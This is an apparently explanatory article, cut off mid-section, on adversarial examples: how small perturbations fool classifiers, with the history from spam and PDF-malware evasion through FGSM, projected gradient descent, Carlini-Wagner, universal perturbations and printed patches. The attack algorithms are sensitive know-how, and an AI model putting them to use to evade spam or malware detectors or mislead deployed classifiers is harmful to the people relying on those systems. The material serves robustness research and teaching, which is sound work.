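# Adversarial examples: how small input perturbations mislead neural networks and the agents built on them

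## What is an adversarial example?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a trained neural network gives a wrong answer, even though the right answer is still the same. The best-known examples are photographs. Lecture notes from MIT show a picture of a pig that an image classifier labels an airliner because of added noise too faint for a person to see. Researchers have built similar inputs for speech recognition, video, text and malware detection.

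The attacker changes the network's input but not the network itself. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, in its current taxonomy (NIST (2025)), calls these attacks *evasion* and uses *poisoning* for attacks that tamper with a system during training.

### Classifiers, gradients and representations

A classifier is a function that takes a list of numbers and returns a label. For a 28-by-28-pixel grey-scale image of a handwritten digit, the list contains 784 brightness values, usually scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and the label is one of the ten digits. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013), which coined the term "adversarial examples", writes the classifier as f: ℝᵐ → {1, …, k}, where m is the number of pixel values and k is the number of labels. A neural network computes a score for every label, and f returns the label with the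 highest score. The scores depend on the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

The loss is a number that measures how wrong the network is on a given input. A common choice is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. This loss is about 0.1 if the probability is 0.9, and about 4.6 if it is 0.01. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss over many labelled examples.

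An attacker can instead hold the weights fixed and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which has one entry per pixel. Each entry gives the rate at which the loss rises as that pixel brightens, so an entry of 3 means that brightening the pixel by 0.01 raises the loss by about 0.03. For a linear classifier, whose score is a weighted sum w·x + b, the gradient of the score is w for every input. For a neural network, the gradient varies from one input to the next and can be computed exactly by applying the chain rule backwards through the layers.

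The list of numbers that an inner layer computes from an input x is called a learned representation, often written φ(x). In AlexNet, one of the image networks that Szegedy and colleagues examined, the last layer before the label scores holds 4,096 such numbers. A data-space attack changes the input itself, such as pixels or words, while a representation-space attack changes the numbers inside the network or a message made of such numbers.

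### The formal definition

Take an input x with true label y, which the network classifies correctly, so that f(x) = y. The altered input x + δ is an adversarial example if three conditions hold:

- ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, so the perturbation δ stays within a budget ε, measured by some stated norm;
- f(x + δ) ≠ y, so the prediction has changed;
- the true label of x + δ is still y.

A researcher who sets a maximum perturbation size can measure the share of inputs on which an attack succeeds. Szegedy and colleagues instead chose a wrong label and searched for the smallest perturbation δ that would make the network assign it, while keeping every pixel between 0 and 1.

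A computer can check the first two conditions but not the third, because nobody has a formula for the true label of an arbitrary image. The formal definition in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* (Sharif, Bauer and Reiter, 2018) therefore has no separate clause about the true label and relies on the distance bound instead.

### Two norms on four pixels

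A norm gives the size of a perturbation as a single number. The L2 norm is ordinary straight-line length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The L∞ norm ("L-infinity") is the largest change to any one pixel. Some work also uses L0, the number of pixels that differ at all. Consider a patch of four pixels with brightness (0.2, 0.5, 0.6, 0.9) and two ways of altering it:

| Perturbation δ | Patch afterwards | L2 | L∞ | L0 |
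|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−0.2, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 0.5, 0.6, 0.9) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 |
| (−0.1, +0.1, −0.1, +0.1) | (0.1, 0.6, 0.5, 1.0) | 0.2 | 0.1 | 4 |

An L2 budget of 0.2 allows both changes, while an L∞ budget of 0.1 allows only the one spread over all four pixels. Image size also matters, since changing every pixel of a 28-by-28 digit by 0.1 gives an L∞ norm of 0.1 but an L2 norm of 2.8. A value of ε is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the norm and the number of pixels.

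The same patch shows how an adversarial perturbation differs from random noise. Suppose a linear classifier has weights (1, −1, 1, −1) and constant b = 0.9, and outputs "yes" when the score is positive. The original patch scores 0.3. The spread-out perturbation moves each pixel against the sign of its weight, which lowers the score by 0.4 and flips the answer. The single-pixel change has the same L2 length but lowers the score by only 0.2, so the answer stays the same. If coin tosses decide whether each pixel goes up or down by 0.1, exactly one of the sixteen possible patterns flips the answer. In the others, the pixels' effects on the score partly or fully cancel, or all raise it. An attacker who has the gradient can use its signs to find the one harmful pattern.

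Adding noise to inputs tests a network on typical disturbances of a given size, whereas an adversarial example tests it on the worst disturbance of that size. Szegedy and colleagues found that a network trained on handwritten digits can do well on noisy images and still misclassify every adversarial example.

*Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) proves a result about convolutional networks, the standard design for images, when their weights are random. For a typical input x, some perturbation of L2 length about ‖x‖/√d is very likely to flip the output, where ‖x‖ is the L2 length of the input and d is the number of values in it. For an image with 784 pixels, that is 1/28 of the image's length, up to a constant factor. The proof assumes a fixed number of layers and smooth activation functions. Networks in use are trained, so the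 result gives a sense of scale but does not predict the perturbation size for any of them.

An unusual input, such as a photograph taken in fog or an animal absent from the training data, may also cause an error, but it isn't an adversarial example unless someone chose it to mislead the network. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues made this distinction in *Adversarial Classification* (2004), noting that ordinary data drift over time, whereas an adversary's data change in response to the classifier. Sharif and colleagues also exclude images that mean nothing to a person but that a network labels as, say, a street sign. Such images have no original whose correct label the attacker must preserve.

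### Where "small" stops meaning "harmless"

A small norm can serve as a stand-in because tiny changes to an image "do not normally change the underlying class", as Szegedy and colleagues put it. A norm is also easy to compute and requires no human judges. It can still mislead, because some changes with a small norm alter the class and some with a large norm do not.

Some changes have a large norm but leave the picture looking the same. Sharif and colleagues cite images of a dog and a horse that another group had rotated and shifted slightly. Anyone would still recognise the animals, but at least 3,010 of the 3,072 colour values in each image had changed, at least one by 0.87 on a scale of 0 to 1. The network classified the dog as a cat and the horse as a truck. A defence against small-norm changes does not cover such cases.

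Other changes have a small norm and do alter what people see. To show this, Sharif and colleagues asked 399 people to label images, each choosing from ten categories. Some saw unaltered images, some saw images altered to mislead a network, and some saw images altered by a similar amount to mislead both the network and people. For the digits, a member of the team made the last kind by hand in a photo editor while watching the network's output. The figures are the average share of correct answers from the human participants:

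| Images and size of change | Unaltered | Altered to mislead the network | Altered to mislead network and people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, just under 5% of pixels (L0) | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| Small colour photographs, L2 distance 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| Small colour photographs, L∞ distance 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

The images were thumbnails, and the perturbation budgets were large. The researchers chose the L2 distance of 6 themselves because they found no published upper limit, and they accept that smaller distances might not fool people. On the digits, people did just as well with the ordinary attack as with no attack, so the results don't mean that earlier adversarial examples misled people too. In practice, if the budget is set too high, a defender who trains a network to give one label to everything within that distance may be teaching it to disagree with people.

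An attack can also change an input so much that its original label may no longer be correct. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2017, first presented in 2013), Biggio, Corona and colleagues altered a handwritten 3 until a linear classifier labelled it a 7. When they added a term that pulled the image towards genuine 7s, the result looked like a mixture of the two digits, and "3" was no longer clearly the right label. Without that term, the image only weakly resembled a 7, but the classifier still got it wrong.

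### What the attacker wants and knows

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model outputs any wrong label. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks a label t in advance and needs f(x + δ) = t. This is harder when there are many labels, but the two kinds of attack are equivalent when there are only two. NIST uses the terms this way, and this is now the common usage. In *Wild Patterns*, a review of the field, Biggio and Roli (2017) prefer "error-generic" and "error-specific" because older security research used "targeted" for attacks on particular users or samples.

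Attackers also differ in what they know about the network. A white-box attacker can see the network's weights and so can compute gradients directly. NIST studies such attackers because they test a system against the worst case. A black-box attacker cannot see the weights but may be able to send queries and receive scores, or only the final label. In some settings, the attacker may get no reply at all. A gray-box attacker has partial knowledge, for example of the network's design but not its weights.

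Biggio and Roli think claims of "zero knowledge" attacks need some qualification, because anyone attacking an animal classifier knows that it learned from pictures of animals and that its inputs are pixels.

One black-box method is to compute the perturbation on a network that the attacker does control, the source network, and then try it on the one under attack, the target network. If it works there, the perturbation has transferred. (The target network is the victim; a targeted attack is one that aims at a chosen label. The two words have no other connection.)

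The definition also applies to agents, which are systems that observe their surroundings and choose actions. An agent's policy is the function that maps its observations to actions. A message is anything one agent passes to another, such as text, raw data or a learned representation. Passing learned representations is called latent communication. For an agent, an adversarial perturbation is a small change to an observation or message that makes the policy choose a different action without changing which action is right.

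### Spam filters and PDF files before 2014

The study of adversarial examples began before 2014, when Szegedy and colleagues presented the conference paper that many accounts treat as its start. Biggio and Roli call that dating a misconception. NIST traces evasion attacks back to theoretical work by Kearns and Li in 1988, and by 2004 spam had made the problem practical.

Dalvi and colleagues treated spam filtering as a game between a filter and a spammer who incurs a penalty for each change to a message. Their filter was a naive Bayes classifier, which adds up the evidence from individual words. It missed 94 of the 481 spam messages in one collection. When the spammer could add up to 20 well-chosen words to each message, it missed all 481. A second filter that accounted for the spammer's strategy missed only 93, but it required knowledge of that strategy and of the penalty for each change.

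The spammer in that study also knew everything about the filter. *Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) removed this assumption and let the attacker only send test messages and see which ones the filter blocked. The attacker tried to stay close to an ideal sales message, with distance measured as a weighted sum of the changes, similar to the norms above. In the median successful run with a 23,000-word dictionary, 23 word changes got a message past a naive Bayes filter and 10 got it past another type of filter. The attacks took about 261,000 and 119,000 queries respectively. In 16% of runs against the first filter and 28% against the second, the attack never found a first word that changed the filter's decision.

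Biggio and colleagues introduced gradient-based attacks. Besides digit classifiers, they attacked detectors that identified malicious PDF files by counting keywords in a file's structure. Deleting content could break the file, so the attacker could only add keywords, up to a set limit. Adding five to ten was enough to get almost any malicious file past a linear detector. The attack was only slightly less effective when the attacker had to train a substitute detector on 100 sample files.

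Neural networks at first looked much more robust in these tests because their scores were almost flat far from the decision boundary, so the attack had almost no slope to follow. When Biggio and colleagues added the pull towards legitimate files, the attack evaded many of these networks as well. The networks had a single hidden layer and worked on keyword counts. In the same year, Szegedy and colleagues independently tried the idea on deep networks that classified photographs.

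## What did Szegedy and colleagues find?

Szegedy and colleagues posted *Intriguing properties of neural networks* on 21 December 2013. The seven researchers, from Google, New York University, the University of Montreal and Facebook, presented it at the 2014 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). In 2024, ICLR named the paper runner-up for its first Test of Time award, which recognized papers from 2013 and 2014 for lasting impact.

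The paper describes adversarial examples and also reports that single units inside a network seem to carry no more meaning than random mixtures of units. The experiments used small networks trained on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits; AlexNet, trained on ImageNet photographs; and QuocNet, a network with about a billion parameters trained on some ten million unlabeled YouTube images.

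### Searching for the smallest change

Many researchers assumed that a network which classifies an image correctly also gives the correct label to every image very close to it. Szegedy and colleagues tested this by searching for counterexamples. For an image x and a wrong label l, they posed the problem:

minimise ‖δ‖₂ subject to f(x + δ) = l and x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ᵐ

The condition f(x + δ) = l is hard to handle, because a label either changes or stays the same and gives no hint about which way to move. The researchers therefore replaced it with a penalty:

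minimise c·‖δ‖ + loss(x + δ, l) subject to x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ᵐ

The loss here measures how far the network is from giving the wrong label l, so reducing it moves the image towards that label. The constant c sets how heavily large perturbations are penalized. If c is very high, the best solution is to leave the image unchanged, and if c is close to zero, the size of the perturbation has almost no effect on the search.

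To solve this, they used box-constrained L-BFGS. L-BFGS is an optimisation method that compares gradients from recent steps to estimate how the slope is changing, so it can choose better steps than it could from the current gradient alone. The box constraint is the limit on pixel values. A line search repeats the optimisation with different values of c. Because c multiplies the size of the perturbation, the closest image comes from the largest c at which the attack still succeeds, although the paper describes the search as one for the smallest c that works. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) describes the goal as finding the constant that gives an adversarial example at minimum distance.

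Tabacof and Valle (2015) spelled out the outer loop as an algorithm in *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images*. They multiplied the loss by the constant instead, starting with a tiny value and doubling it until the label changed. They then repeatedly halved the interval between a value that failed and one that succeeded. The search has one unknown per pixel value, which meant 784 for a digit and 146,523 for a photograph in their study. Training a network at that time could involve hundreds of millions of weights, so attacking one image took much less computation.

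The penalty method finds the smallest perturbation that works if the loss is convex, meaning bowl-shaped with no separate dips. A neural network's loss is not convex, so each perturbation the method finds gives only an upper limit on the size of the smallest one.

### Ostriches and handwritten digits

The search found a close adversarial example for every image the researchers tried, on every network. For AlexNet, they chose photographs at random, without discarding any, and altered them until the network labelled each one "ostrich". Over 64 examples, the perturbations had an average size of 0.0065. For the digits, the paper defines size as the root-mean-square change per pixel. If the same definition applies to AlexNet, 0.0065 is about 1.7 of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. The researchers magnified the differences tenfold to make them visible in print. They also trained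 a car detector on QuocNet's last layer, and similarly faint changes stopped it recognising cars.

They compared several kinds of classifier on MNIST. In the table below, the weight penalty is a term added during training to discourage large weights, and the last column gives the average perturbation needed to reduce accuracy on the training digits to zero.

| Classifier | Error on unaltered test digits | Average perturbation size |
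|---|---|---|
| Linear, weight penalty 0.0001 | 7.4% | 0.062 |
| Linear, weight penalty 0.01 | 9.4% | 0.10 |
| Linear, weight penalty 1 | 20% | 0.14 |
| Network, two hidden layers of 100 units | 1.64% | 0.058 |
| Network, two hidden layers of 200 units | 1.54% | 0.065 |
| Autoencoder with 400 units, plus classifier | 1.9% | 0.086 |

A perturbation of size 0.06 on a 784-pixel digit has an L2 norm of about 1.7. The strongest weight penalty more than doubled the perturbation an attacker needed, but the classifier then got one test digit in five wrong. The lightly penalised linear classifier could be fooled by changes about as small as those that fooled the networks with hidden layers. The weakness therefore does not require depth, a point that later explanations took up.

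Random noise reduced accuracy far less than adversarial perturbations did. Adversarial perturbations of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero while leaving the digits legible. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, about sixteen times larger, made the digits barely legible to people, yet accuracy was still 51%.

### The same images on other networks

Szegedy and colleagues tested whether the perturbations depended on accidents of one training run. They took the training digits they had altered to fool each of the six classifiers and fed them to the other five, whose error rates ranged from 2% to 87%.

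Some of these figures overstate transfer, because the target classifier also made errors on unaltered digits. The linear classifier with the strongest penalty mislabelled 21.2% of the unaltered training digits and 21.1% of those altered for the 100-unit network. The two networks with hidden layers made no errors on the original training digits, so their results are easier to interpret. Perturbations computed on the 200-unit network caused 20.3% error on the 100-unit network, and perturbations computed on the 100-unit network caused 6.6% error on the 200-unit network. Perturbations computed on the linear classifier with the strongest penalty were the most effective overall, causing 34% to 76% error on the other classifiers, but they were also the largest.

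All six classifiers had learned from the same digits, which could explain why they shared errors. The researchers therefore split the 60,000 training images into two halves and trained three new networks, A and B on the first half and C on the second. A and C had the same design, with two hidden layers of 100 units each, while B's hidden layers had 123 and 456 units. All three misclassified about 2% of unaltered test digits. The table gives their error rates on altered test digits.

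| Change to the test digits | Error of A | Error of B | Error of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computed on A, size 0.062 | 100% | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| Computed on B, size 0.059 | 6.25% | 100% | 5.1% |
| Computed on C, size 0.058 | 8.2% | 8.2% | 100% |
| Random noise, size 0.06 | 2.2% | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| Computed on A, enlarged to 0.1 | 100% | 98% | 43% |
| Computed on B, enlarged to 0.1 | 96% | 100% | 22% |
| Computed on C, enlarged to 0.1 | 27% | 50% | 100% |
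| Random noise, size 0.1 | 2.6% | 2.8% | 2.7% |

At their original size, perturbations transferred only weakly between networks trained on different halves of the data, causing two to four times as much error as noise of the same size. The 26.2% error from A to B is an outlier, since perturbations from B to A caused only 6.25%. When the perturbations were enlarged, images altered for A caused 43% error on C, a network trained on none of A's images, while noise of the same size still had almost no effect. The search makes each perturbation as small as it can, so the altered image lies only just across the source network's boundary. The same direction was often harmful to the other networks too, but the original perturbations were too small to cross their boundaries.

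This small experiment used three non-convolutional networks and one set of digits, but it showed that adversarial examples do not depend entirely on one network's training images.

### A limit on how far the output can move

Szegedy and colleagues also examined AlexNet's weights to see how much each layer could amplify a small change. The measure they used is a Lipschitz constant. A layer φₖ has Lipschitz constant Lₖ if, for every input x and every change r,

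‖φₖ(x) − φₖ(x + r)‖ ≤ Lₖ‖r‖

Most of AlexNet's layers compute max(0, Wx + b), where W is a matrix of weights and b is a list of constants. If two inputs differ by r, their values of Wx + b differ by Wr, because b cancels out. The length of Wr is at most ‖W‖·‖r‖, where ‖W‖ is the largest singular value of W, the most that W can stretch any vector. Replacing negative numbers with zero never moves two numbers further apart, so the layer's Lipschitz constant is at most ‖W‖.

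Each layer acts on the output of the one before, so the bounds multiply. The published bounds are 2.75, 10, 7, 7.5 and 11 for the five convolutional layers and 3.12, 4 and 4 for the three fully connected layers:

2.75 × 10 × 7 × 7.5 × 11 × 3.12 × 4 × 4 = 792,792

By this calculation, a perturbation of length 0.001 could change the label scores by at most about 793. The product leaves out normalisation layers, which the paper bounds separately.

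Such a large number does not prove that the network is unstable, because the layers may not all amplify the same perturbation by their maximum amounts. Suppose one layer multiplies the first of two numbers by 10 and the second by 0.1, and the next layer does the reverse. Each layer has a bound of 10, so the product is 100, but together they return every input unchanged, so the true constant is 1. The researchers stressed that their figures were upper bounds and that large bounds do not imply that adversarial examples exist.

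A small enough bound would guarantee that small perturbations can't change the label. Suppose the correct label's score is 10 points ahead of the next one. If the list of scores moves by a distance s, the gap between any two of them shrinks by at most √2·s. An attacker therefore needs a perturbation of length at least 10/(√2·L), where L is the bound for the whole network. If L were 1, no perturbation shorter than about 7.1 could change the label. With L at 792,792, the guaranteed distance is about 0.000009, which is too small to be useful. The bound has to be small relative to the lead, because dividing every score by 1,000 would shrink L without making the network any safer.

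The first convolutional layer alone could amplify a change by up to 2.75 times, so instability may begin there. Szegedy and colleagues suggested penalising the upper bound on each layer's amplification during training. They acknowledged that these bounds could not explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks.

### Perturbing the hidden layers during training

The researchers also tried adding adversarial examples to the training data. They kept a pool of these examples, continually replaced some with new ones, and mixed the pool with the original digits. A network with two hidden layers of 100 units reached a test error below 1.2%. Networks of that size usually reached 1.6% with a weight penalty alone and about 1.3% with dropout, which switches off random units during training.

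The improvement appeared only when Szegedy and colleagues generated adversarial examples for the output of each layer and used them to train the layers above. These representation-space perturbations seemed to help much more when applied to the higher layers than perturbing the pixels did. The researchers described this as an initial observation and planned a systematic comparison. The error rates are for ordinary digits, so they measure accuracy, not resistance to attack.

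A year later, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, called the evidence on this point inconsistent. The original result came from a network of sigmoid units, whose outputs cannot exceed a fixed limit. In networks without such a limit, training made the hidden values very large, so a perturbation of fixed size no longer mattered. Goodfellow and colleagues found that perturbing the input usually worked better for those networks. Perturbing the final hidden layer led to underfitting, where the network fails to learn even its training data well.

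### Single units and random directions

The paper also examined what hidden units represent. Earlier researchers had interpreted a unit by collecting the images that activated it most strongly and looking for what they had in common. Szegedy and colleagues did this for single units and for random directions, which are random weighted mixtures of all the units in a layer. In tests with both MNIST and AlexNet, the images for a random direction seemed to share a theme, such as a rounded stroke at the top of a digit, just as clearly as those for a single unit. The researchers concluded that meaning lies in the whole space of activations rather than in individual units.

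They judged this by eye. *Network Dissection* (2017) describes a numerical test on one layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes. The test counted how many distinct concepts, such as objects, parts and textures, matched the image regions where some unit responded strongly. The researchers then rotated the layer's 256 axes at random, which turned each unit into a mixture of the old ones. The count fell by 80%, even though the rotation destroyed no information, since the next layer could undo it exactly. The original units therefore did have a special role. The test can detect only concepts that people have labelled in its image collection.

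The 2013 observation nevertheless had a long influence. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, traces the modern discussion of polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things, to observations like this one. Superposition, the idea that a layer stores more features than it has dimensions, so their directions overlap, became a leading explanation for such neurons. Many researchers then stopped studying individual neurons.

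Work from November 2026 disputes that general lesson. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, examined a Qwen language model and found that most neurons have a single or clearly dominant function, though some are genuinely polysemantic. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to a language model's output and found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

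The dispute is still open. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token, the unit of text they process, to keep their predictions almost unchanged. Larger models needed more neurons but a smaller share of their total. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many as the smallest. This study concerns language models, so *Network Dissection* remains the more direct check on the 2013 claim about image networks.

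### Rare but dense "pockets"

Szegedy and colleagues ended by asking how a network can do well on new images yet misclassify images that look identical to them. They guessed that adversarial examples are extremely improbable, so a test set almost never contains one, but also "dense (much like the rational numbers)", so one lies close to almost every image. They added that they did not know how often such examples occur. Elsewhere in the paper, they described adversarial examples as low-probability "pockets".

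*A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (Tanay and Griffin, 2016) turns the analogy into a toy classifier that tells positive numbers from negative ones. It is right for every irrational number and wrong for every rational one. A number drawn at random from a continuous range is irrational with probability 1, so the classifier passes any random test. Yet every number has rational numbers arbitrarily close to it, and the classifier gets all of them wrong. Tanay and Griffin accepted that such a rule would produce the puzzle but asked why training would create one. They proposed instead that a smooth boundary can run close to the data.

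The analogy also can't be literally true for a network whose scores vary continuously with the pixels. If a wrong label scores highest by a clear margin on one image, it also scores highest on every image close enough to it. Each such adversarial example therefore lies in a region of other adversarial examples, and the question is how large these regions are.

Later measurements found that the regions containing adversarial images are larger than the word "pockets" suggests. According to the survey *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020), Gu and Rigazio found that these regions have a relatively large volume and are locally continuous. Tabacof and Valle added random noise to 125 adversarial images for each of three classifiers. They needed noise considerably stronger than the original perturbation to remove the adversarial label completely. Adversarial images are therefore not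 isolated points, although the regions around the original images were much more stable.

The evidence that adversarial examples have low probability is mixed. *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples* (2018) cites a study in which a model detected targeted adversarial digits by their low probability under the model. It also cites a demonstration that adversarial examples can exist where data are common, which contradicts the claim that they must be rare.

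Goodfellow and colleagues, who included two members of the original team, argued that transfer was also hard to explain if errors sat at scattered, precise points, because separately trained networks would have little reason to make the same ones. They rejected the comparison with the rational numbers and proposed that adversarial examples fill broad, connected regions, where the direction of a perturbation matters more than the exact point it reaches.

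## How are the perturbations computed?

The L-BFGS search that first produced adversarial examples for deep networks required solving a long optimisation problem for every image. In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues found that a single gradient calculation is often enough. Their attack is called the fast gradient sign method, and many later attacks repeat or refine this step.

### One step along the signs of the gradient

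Let L(x) be the loss on an input x with its true label, and let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the d input values. For a small perturbation δ, a straight-line approximation gives

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + g_dδ_d

The attacker wants the largest possible sum but may change no value by more than ε, which is an L∞ budget. This budget limits each value separately, so the attacker can choose each δᵢ without regard to the others. The term gᵢδᵢ can never exceed ε|gᵢ|. It reaches that maximum when δᵢ is +ε for a positive gᵢ and −ε for a negative one. The best perturbation is therefore

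δ = ε · sign(g)

and the approximate loss rises by ε(|g₁| + … + |g_d|). The sum in brackets is the L1 norm of the gradient, so the rise is ε‖g‖₁.

Suppose a linear classifier has weights (2, −1, 3) and answers "yes" when the score is positive. The input (0.2, 0.6, 0.1) scores 0.4 − 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.1, and "yes" is correct. To raise the loss, the attacker must lower the score, so they move each value against the sign of its weight. If each value can change by at most 0.05, the input becomes (0.15, 0.65, 0.05). The new score is 0.3 − 0.65 + 0.15 = −0.2, and the answer changes to "no". The score fell by 0.05 × (2 + 1 + 3) = 0.3. Any limit above 0.1/6, or about 0.017, would have been enough.

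If the classifier converts its score s into a probability with the logistic function, the loss is ln(1 + e⁻ˢ). The perturbation raises it from 0.644 to 0.798, an increase of 0.154, while the formula ε‖g‖₁ predicts 0.143. The formula gives a slight underestimate because the loss is curved, but no other perturbation within the budget raises the loss more. In a deep network, the gradient can change direction within the budget, so the single step may not be the best one.

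In the best-known demonstration, Goodfellow and colleagues added the sign pattern to a photograph of a panda with ε = 0.007, roughly the smallest brightness step in an ordinary image file, and the network GoogLeNet labelled the result a gibbon. They also measured error rates on whole test sets. On handwritten digits with ε = 0.25, a linear classifier misclassified 99.9% of the altered images, and a network with hidden layers misclassified 89.4%, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its mistakes. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten categories, a convolutional network misclassified 87.15% of the altered images with ε = 0.1.

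A budget of 0.25 is a quarter of the full brightness range, so the changes to the digits are clearly visible. The researchers defended it by arguing that each pixel of a digit is essentially ink or no ink, and that people can still read the result.

### Many small steps

Taking one large step works less well when the attacker wants a particular wrong label. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* compared it with a version that takes many small steps, with a randomly chosen wrong label as the target for each image. On digits, one step succeeded for 42% of images and many steps for 100%. On ImageNet photographs, the success rates were 2% and 99%.

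Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the repeated version a standard test under the name projected gradient descent. For an L∞ budget it works as follows:

1. Start at a random point within the budget around the original image.
2. Compute the gradient at the current point and move every pixel by a small step α in the direction of its sign.
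3. Project the result back into the budget. If a pixel began at 0.60, the budget is 0.05 and the steps have taken it to 0.67, set it to 0.65. Keep every pixel between 0 and 1 as well.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times.
5. Restart from other random points and keep the image with the highest loss.

One update is x ← Π(x + α · sign(g)), where Π is the projection. The attack increases the loss by descending on the negative of the loss, which is why its name includes the word "descent".

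The repeated version is stronger because a gradient describes the loss only near the point where the attacker computes it. Brightening a pixel may raise the loss at first but lower it once other pixels have changed. The attacker can reverse the change after recomputing the gradient. Restarts help when one run ends at a low local maximum of the loss. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) notes that they help especially against networks trained for robustness.

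Mądry and colleagues measured the difference on two networks they had trained to resist attack. The table gives the share of altered test images each network still classified correctly.

| Attack | Digits, ε = 0.3 | CIFAR-10 photographs, ε = 8 of 255 brightness steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| Fast gradient sign | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| Projected gradient, fewer steps | 93.2% (40 steps) | 50.0% (7 steps) |
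| Projected gradient, more steps | 91.8% (100 steps) | 45.8% (20 steps) |
| Projected gradient, 100 steps and 20 restarts | 89.3% | not reported |

A tester who used only the fast method would have overstated the photograph network's accuracy under attack by about ten percentage points.

To see whether the attack was likely to be missing better perturbations, Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The runs found many different perturbations, but the final losses for each image were very similar. The researchers conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better, though they accepted that isolated perturbations with higher loss might exist.

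The attack can be checked more directly on networks whose best perturbation can be calculated mathematically. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, built small linear networks of this kind and attacked them with 50 steps and five restarts. The cosine similarity between the attack's perturbations and the theoretical best, where 1 means the same direction, averaged between 0.92 and 0.97, compared with about zero for random perturbations. A linear network's scores have no curves that could mislead the attack, so this result confirms that the algorithm works but is little evidence about whether it misses stronger perturbations in deep networks.

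### The smallest change that produces a chosen label

Projected gradient descent takes a budget as given and looks for the highest loss inside it. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, returned to the older problem of finding the smallest perturbation that gives a chosen label t. Their L2 attack minimises

‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ)

where f(x′) = max(highest score of any other label − score of t, −κ)

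Suppose κ is zero, label t scores 4 and its strongest rival scores 7. Then f is 3, and reducing the sum means narrowing that gap while keeping δ small. Once t scores at least as high as its rival, f stays at zero and only the size of δ affects the sum. A positive κ makes the attack continue until t leads by κ, so the network is more confident in its mistake.

The constant c multiplies the term for the label, as in Tabacof and Valle's search. In their comparison of designs, Carlini and Wagner used 20 rounds, each with 10,000 optimisation steps, to find the smallest c that worked. They also replaced each pixel with ½(tanh(w) + 1) and searched over w. This value always lies between 0 and 1, so every candidate is a valid image without clipping.

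For every ImageNet photograph they tried, their attacks made the network output the wrong label they had chosen. Under the L∞ norm, changing only the lowest bit of each pixel was enough. The L∞ attack took about ten times as long as repeated gradient-sign steps, though no attack took more than a few minutes per image.

All these methods remain in use. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) tests its networks with the fast gradient sign method, projected gradient descent and the Carlini-Wagner attack. For projected gradient descent, it sets the step size to 2.5ε divided by the number of steps, so a pixel can cross the whole allowed range and move partway back.

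### One change for many images

The attacks described so far compute a new perturbation for each image. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) presents an algorithm that searches for a single perturbation v that changes a network's label on most images. The algorithm starts with v = 0 and goes through a collection of images one by one. For each image x, if x + v still has the original label, the algorithm finds the smallest extra change that would change the label and adds it to v. It then projects v back to within the allowed size. It repeats its passes through the collection until v changes the labels of a large enough share of the images.

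The researchers computed v from 10,000 training images, allowing each pixel to change by at most 10 of 255 brightness steps. They then added v to 50,000 images not used to compute it. This changed between 78% and 94% of the labels, depending on which of six ImageNet networks they tested. With only 500 training images, fewer than one for each of ImageNet's 1,000 categories, v still changed more than 30% of labels on GoogLeNet. The networks gave most of the altered images one of a few labels, which the algorithm had not chosen in advance.

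An attacker who prints the perturbation does not need to keep it faint. In *Adversarial Patch* (2017), Brown, Mané and colleagues allowed any change inside a small area and none outside it. They computed the patch by pasting it into random photographs at random positions, sizes and angles, and adjusting its pixels by gradient steps to raise the average log-probability of a chosen label. Averaging over many scenes produces a patch that also works in scenes the attacker has never seen.

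In one demonstration, a network labelled a photograph of a table with a banana on it "banana" with 97% confidence. When a printed patch was placed on the table, the same network labelled the scene "toaster" with 99% confidence. A patch worked far better than a same-sized picture of a real toaster. The patch also had some effect on a phone app whose network the researchers had not used, but only when it filled a large part of the picture.

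A patch only loosely fits the definition of an adversarial example because anyone can see it, although the banana is still in the image. Brown and colleagues argue that the patch's visibility matters little when nobody checks the images, and that a bystander may mistake the sticker for art. A defence that covers only small changes to each pixel is not guaranteed to stop a patch.

### Searching without the gradient

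An attacker who cannot see the weights can still estimate the gradient by sending queries. The simplest way is to raise one colour value of one pixel slightly, lower it slightly, and compare the two losses. Estimating the full gradient this way for a colour image of 299 by 299 pixels takes 536,406 queries, two for each colour value.

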